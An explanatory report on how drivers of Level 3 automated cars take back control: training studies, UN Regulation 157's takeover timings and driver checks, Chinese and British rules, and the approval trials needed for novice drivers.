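Neither the Nottingham experiment nor Wang's trial tested drivers again after the day of the training. Wang and colleagues propose repeating the simulator test weeks or months later, or recording how trained drivers take over in their own cars. Later tests matter because a Level 3 owner may go weeks without a takeover request, and the drift over five days in Nottingham shows that habits can change quickly even with daily use. The University of Nottingham (2020) also acknowledges that the recent training probably motivated the CHAT drivers, and that a checklist does not replace knowledge and practice.

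There is better evidence that training can carry over to real roads, at least for speed of response. In *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training*, Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2019) trained 60 inexperienced people with a video in the car, an augmented reality programme or a virtual reality simulator. The participants then went out on public roads in a car controlled by a hidden person (the Wizard of Oz method). The results suggest that virtual and augmented reality taught people more than the video did and led to faster reactions to takeover requests. Since every group had some training, the study does not show how much any of the methods improves on no training. A quick reaction also does not show that the driver understood the traffic.

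An earlier simulator study, *Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers*, found that the type of training (a headset, a manual or a fixed simulator) affected how people later took over. Sportillo favours headsets over test drives with an instructor because they are portable and fairly cheap, so driving schools and dealers could use them.

Training for manual driving also helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues cite a field study by Pradhan and colleagues that tested FOCAL, a programme that trains novices' attention. Trained novices looked inside the car for 2.5 seconds or longer in 41.9 per cent of situations, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who had a placebo programme. So training can change drivers' glance habits on real roads. These habits may be harder to keep up in a Level 3 car, though, because its drivers, unlike manual drivers, are allowed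 to look down for that long.

### Should the driving test include takeovers?

Adding takeovers to the driving test would reach every new driver before they bought a Level 3 car, and the test strongly influences what learners practise. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, expects this. In *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)*, he notes that the British test has already changed to include following a satnav, and says that further change "seems inevitable". Wang's trial gives some support for adding takeovers, since its participants were the kind of people who had just passed a test, and even training without practice made them faster.

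One practical objection to this training is that drivers take over differently in different cars. Turning the wheel is enough in some, but the Volvo in Gothenburg required the driver to hold two buttons, so a movement learned in the test car might be wrong in the driver's own. Many candidates will also not drive a Level 3 car for years, and nobody has shown that the effects of training last even a month. Instructors would need training first. Shaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors and found that neither group accurately understood what automated cars could do or would require of drivers.

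The largest objection to a new test is that it would miss almost everyone who drives. Gooding says about 40 million licence holders in Britain do not expect to take another test, and he suggests that carmakers coach them through the screens already in their cars. *Passed your driving test?* (Ingram, 2026) reports that the chief executive of XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, wants customers to pass a test before they can use the automated features.

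A test in the car reaches experienced drivers as well as new ones, uses the controls they will have, and comes when they are about to need it. The car could also repeat the test after a long gap. But a manufacturer that sets its own pass mark has a reason to keep it low, and a test taken by the buyer does not cover a spouse who borrows the car unless each driver has to pass.

The evidence fits splitting the training between the licensing test and practice in the driver's own car. The test could cover what is the same in every car, such as the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 and the need to look round before taking control, and candidates could answer questions on this without a Level 3 car. Drivers could then practise the movements in the car they are going to use, to a standard set by an independent body. Before making either part compulsory, regulators would need a trial that follows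 trained and untrained owners for months and checks whether the trained ones still notice vehicles in their mirrors when they take over.

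## What regulators require and which cars are on the road

Governments have not yet made takeover training compulsory, but they already regulate the handover. Their rules mostly specify how long the car must keep driving after a takeover request, how it must check on the driver, and how it must stop if the driver does not respond. They are much less specific about how well the driver must drive after taking over.

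### UN Regulation 157

The most detailed rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without further input from the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Drivers can use the systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier or similar separation between opposing traffic. The speed limit rose from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour in January 2023, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself during an automatic stop is still limited to 60.

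The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. For a system failure or an unexpected event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
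|---|---|
| Immediately | Show a visual signal, together with a sound, a vibration or both, and shut down films, games and similar content on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Strengthen the warning and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel |
| Up to 10 seconds | Keep driving, slowing down if necessary but stopping only if the situation requires it |
| 10 seconds or later | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

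A driver can therefore expect at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. In the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver can still take over while the car slows. After it stops, she must restart the engine before using the system again.

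For a planned event, these rules give the driver more than ten seconds. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, so it has to request the takeover at least 524 metres before the event. A driver who took over and kept the same speed would reach the event 14.5 seconds after the request. At 60 kilometres an hour, the distance is about 200 metres and the time 12 seconds. Both times are near the top of the 5 to 15 seconds that experimenters have recommended.

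The requirement for a sound or vibration agrees with the experiments. Shutting down the screen should help drivers leave what they were doing, but the rule covers only the car's own displays, so a driver holding a phone or magazine still has to put it down herself. The regulation also forbids the car from switching automatically to a Level 2 mode after the handover, which should reduce confusion about who is driving.

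#### Checking the driver

While the system is on, the car must detect whether the driver is in her seat, belted and available. It must request a takeover if she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It can count her as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, for example from her blinking, her eyelids, a deliberate head or body movement, or her use of a control that only the driver can operate. Otherwise it must warn her immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must request a takeover.

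Under these limits, a car could take up to 55 seconds to begin stopping for a driver who had fallen asleep: 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request to take over and 10 more before the stopping manoeuvre. At 130 kilometres an hour, it would cover about two kilometres in that time. The car would still be driving itself, so the delay is dangerous only if the driver has to take over during those 55 seconds.

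The checks are suited to detecting sleep or absence, but they can't detect whether a driver is absorbed in something else. The woman reading in the traffic jam blinks and moves her head, so she counts as available. The drivers who looked away for longest in Daimler's simulator, nearly half of whom collided, would probably have passed the checks too.

The regulation has a second check for the handover. The car counts the driver as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, if she is looking at the mirrors, or if her head is turned mainly towards the driving task. If she only takes hold of the wheel, the automation may not switch off until the car has confirmed that she is attentive. But if she holds the wheel and overrides the system by braking or accelerating, the automation ends and the rules require no check of her gaze, so she could take control while still looking at her lap.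 This matters because Li and colleagues found that drivers sometimes take control before looking at the road.

### The next UN regulation

The United Nations has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, No. 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a parallel global regulation that also suits countries where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

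According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the drafting, the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on how the manufacturer manages safety, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring of the cars once people are using them. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that depends on a human fallback must verify that this person is ready before it hands over control.

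GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal to define where a driver should be looking to count as ready. The area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and the proposed guidance allows that for some systems and situations a look at one zone could be enough. Drivers in Gothenburg usually looked at the instrument display first, to read the takeover message. If a regulator accepted that glance alone, a driver could pass the check without seeing the road. Regulation 157 is stricter, because its gaze criteria cover only the road ahead and the mirrors.

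### China's standard

China has its own binding standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026. The authorities approved it on 30 July 2026, the industry ministry published it on 4 August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, the standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. A system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and a Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver can take over.

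The Chinese rule's capability test could be stricter than Regulation 157's availability test, because it could also detect a driver who is awake but absorbed in an article. In practice, that will depend on the evidence inspectors accept. If open eyes and blinking are enough, the Chinese rule adds little to Regulation 157.

The inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety procedures and safety file, and independent laboratories will then test the system on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The standard also covers what manufacturers must tell users, including the system's limits and when the user's role changes. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a February 2026 draft required the driver to respond promptly to a request to take over, and the car to start reducing the risk by itself if the driver did not.

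A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026 but not yet enacted, would require manufacturers or importers to train owners and managers of automated cars and provide manuals and videos on emergency operation. They would also be responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving, unless they could prove that the system had nothing to do with the violations. The training requirement covers only owners and managers, so someone who borrows the car could miss the training.

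### The British user-in-charge

British officials no longer use SAE International's levels. They use a legal role called the "user-in-charge", which the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed in 2022 and Parliament adopted in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The user-in-charge sits in the car and could operate its controls, but is not its driver while the self-driving feature is on. She does not have to watch the road and is not responsible for steering or braking, but she must be qualified and fit to drive. When the car requests a takeover, she immediately becomes the driver again and is responsible for taking back control. However, drivers in Gothenburg took about 15 seconds to return to their normal way of looking at the road.

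In a government consultation on automated lane keeping, many respondents doubted that ten seconds would be long enough for someone doing another activity to take back control, and many wanted users to keep their eyes on the road. The Law Commissions disagreed, because a self-driving feature that people had to watch would have little appeal.

#### Testing the ten seconds

The government then commissioned the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a study of which activities leave people able to resume driving in time. The research company Lacuna Agency ran it with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. The 97 participants, chosen to represent the British driving population, each made eight drives in a simulator at one of the two universities. After two to four minutes of automated driving, the car requested a takeover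 with a beep and a visual alert.

The researchers used two motorway scenes. In one, the car was travelling at 68 miles an hour in light traffic when a roadworks sign appeared, and the driver was supposed to slow down. In the other, the car was travelling at 37 miles an hour in a jam that then cleared, and the driver was supposed to speed up. A driver who changed speed correctly had presumably understood why the car had handed over control.

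Before the request, participants did either nothing or one of six tasks: watching a film on a phone in a cradle, playing Tetris on a handheld phone, reading a magazine, doing a wordsearch or sudoku, sipping water from a cup, or moving cotton balls from a packet to a cup as if eating popcorn.

Drivers who were reading a magazine put it down easily and took over quickly and consistently. Phone users also took over quickly, but often because they did not stop what they were doing first, and some were still using the phone as they began to drive. Small physical tasks, such as putting the lid back on a pen, caused delays.

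Takeovers were slower and more variable at the roadworks than in the clearing jam, though the average difference was under half a second. Watching a film on the cradled phone, eating the pretend popcorn and doing a puzzle all delayed responses significantly at the roadworks and had less effect in the jam. The activities did not significantly affect how far drivers strayed from their lane. After the request, drivers looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors.

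Some participants needed more than ten seconds, which the researchers conclude raises concerns about the ten-second period. They also conclude that many activities can impair awareness, and that users need explicit instructions to stop the activity completely and look around before they take control.

The evidence against the ten-second rule is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Participants had 30 seconds, did not know about the rule, and had been told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. People generally take longer when they have more time, so some slow participants might have been faster with a deadline. At Loughborough, participants also had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control, whereas at UCL they just used the wheel or pedals. However, an owner who has never read the manual may not know about the deadline either.

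A better reason for concern is a 2017 experiment by Lu and colleagues, cited in the department's review of earlier research. People needed to watch a traffic scene for 7 to 20 seconds before they could reproduce the positions of the cars, and for at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds. Ten seconds is plenty of time to take the wheel, but a driver who has to merge into faster traffic may need longer to judge the gap.

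### The market in late 2026

The rules have become more complete, but two well-known carmakers are leaving Level 3, at least temporarily. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade magazine *Autohaus*, reported in November 2026 that Mercedes and BMW were giving it up for now, as driver-assistance systems took on more tasks and robotaxis spread. This makes commercial sense because a good Level 2 system gives buyers much of the same comfort on more roads and leaves the driver responsible for watching. Level 3 lets the driver look away, but under Regulation 157 only on motorway-type roads, and it requires the carmaker to build a system that copes without supervision.

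China is moving in the other direction. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the government conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025. Several cities run road tests, and a Chongqing law that took effect on 1 November 2026 regulates them, including tests on mountain roads. Under a national plan, China aims for large-scale use of automated driving by 2030. In *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the new standard, the industry researcher Ji Xuehong predicts that Level 3 will reach scale between the second half of 2026 and 2027. Two approved models are a small base for that forecast.

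In October 2025, General Motors announced an "eyes-off" system for 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric car. It presented the plan as an extension of Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, and cited the hundreds of millions of miles that customers had driven with it. Those miles are good evidence about how the car steers and brakes but weak evidence about handovers, because Super Cruise drivers have to watch the road and drivers using the eyes-off system will not have to.

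### Does the car's fallback make a slow driver safe?

If a Level 3 car keeps driving after a takeover request and stops safely when nobody responds, it may not matter much whether the driver takes two seconds or eight to take over. Regulation 157 gives this argument considerable support because it requires an approved car to avoid foreseeable, preventable collisions, to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed, and to brake as hard as necessary in an emergency.

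An approved car must therefore be able to stop behind the crash whether or not the woman in the traffic jam looks up. If she responds slowly, the car stops with its hazard lights flashing. Many simulator experiments leave it to the driver to prevent the collision, so their crash rates overstate the danger of responding slowly in a car that meets the regulation.

The argument is much weaker for a driver who responds quickly but badly, because the fallback protects her only until she takes over. After that, the car still has its ordinary safety systems, such as emergency braking, but it no longer has to choose a safe path. In two of the simulator experiments, most of the drivers who collided hit a vehicle in the next lane. They would have been safer doing nothing in a car that could stop itself.

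The regulation partly addresses this by allowing the car to weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, and to delay handing over until an emergency manoeuvre has ended. It does not require either, so two approved cars could respond differently to the same mistaken turn of the wheel.

The fallback also has limits. It can respond only to what the sensors detect. A severe failure may leave the car unable to meet the regulation's requirements, and then how quickly the driver takes over matters again, though the regulation assumes such failures are very rare. A car that cannot safely reach the hard shoulder stops in its lane. Stopping there is a modest risk in a jam, but at 130 kilometres an hour the car takes about nine seconds to stop at the maximum normal braking rate, with fast traffic behind it.

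On balance, the fallback is a good reason not to approve or reject a car based on average takeover times, but the quality of takeovers should still be tested, especially for novices. In the experiments, novices took over about as quickly as experienced drivers but controlled the car less steadily.

### What approval would have to test

Regulation 157's provisions on the takeover request, the driver checks and the return to manual driving do not mention driving experience or set a standard for how well a person must take over. The manufacturer must show the testing body that the car can tell when a driver is available, and it could do this with any adult in the seat. The regulation's benchmark of a competent and careful human driver applies to the system's driving. Published accounts of the Chinese standard describe tests of the system but no trials with inexperienced drivers. A carmaker could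 apparently meet these requirements without testing how novices take over.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the new UN rules but warns that showing a car can drive itself is different from ensuring that an everyday driver can operate it safely.

To close the gap, a regulator would have to ask for trials with members of the public, including a separate group in their first year of driving. The trials should count each driver's first takeover, since people get faster with practice. Drivers should be holding a phone or a magazine when the request comes, with another vehicle approaching from behind. The manufacturer would report how many drivers looked at the road and the mirrors before taking control, how many collided, and how many never responded, instead of an average that leaves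 out the last group.

Such a trial need not be very large to detect common problems. If 59 novices all succeeded, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one novice in 20 fails, because at a true failure rate of 5 per cent the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. At the same confidence level, showing that fewer than one in 100 fails would take 299 novices without a failure. For one in 1,000 it would take about 3,000, which is hardly practical for each new model.

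Rarer failures can only be found on the road, so it is sensible that the draft UN regulation also relies on monitoring cars in use. Regulation 157 already requires cars to record their interactions with the driver. To help find these failures, the record would have to include where the driver was looking when the automation ended, what the car did in the next 15 seconds, and the date of her licence, which she could enter once when first setting up the system.
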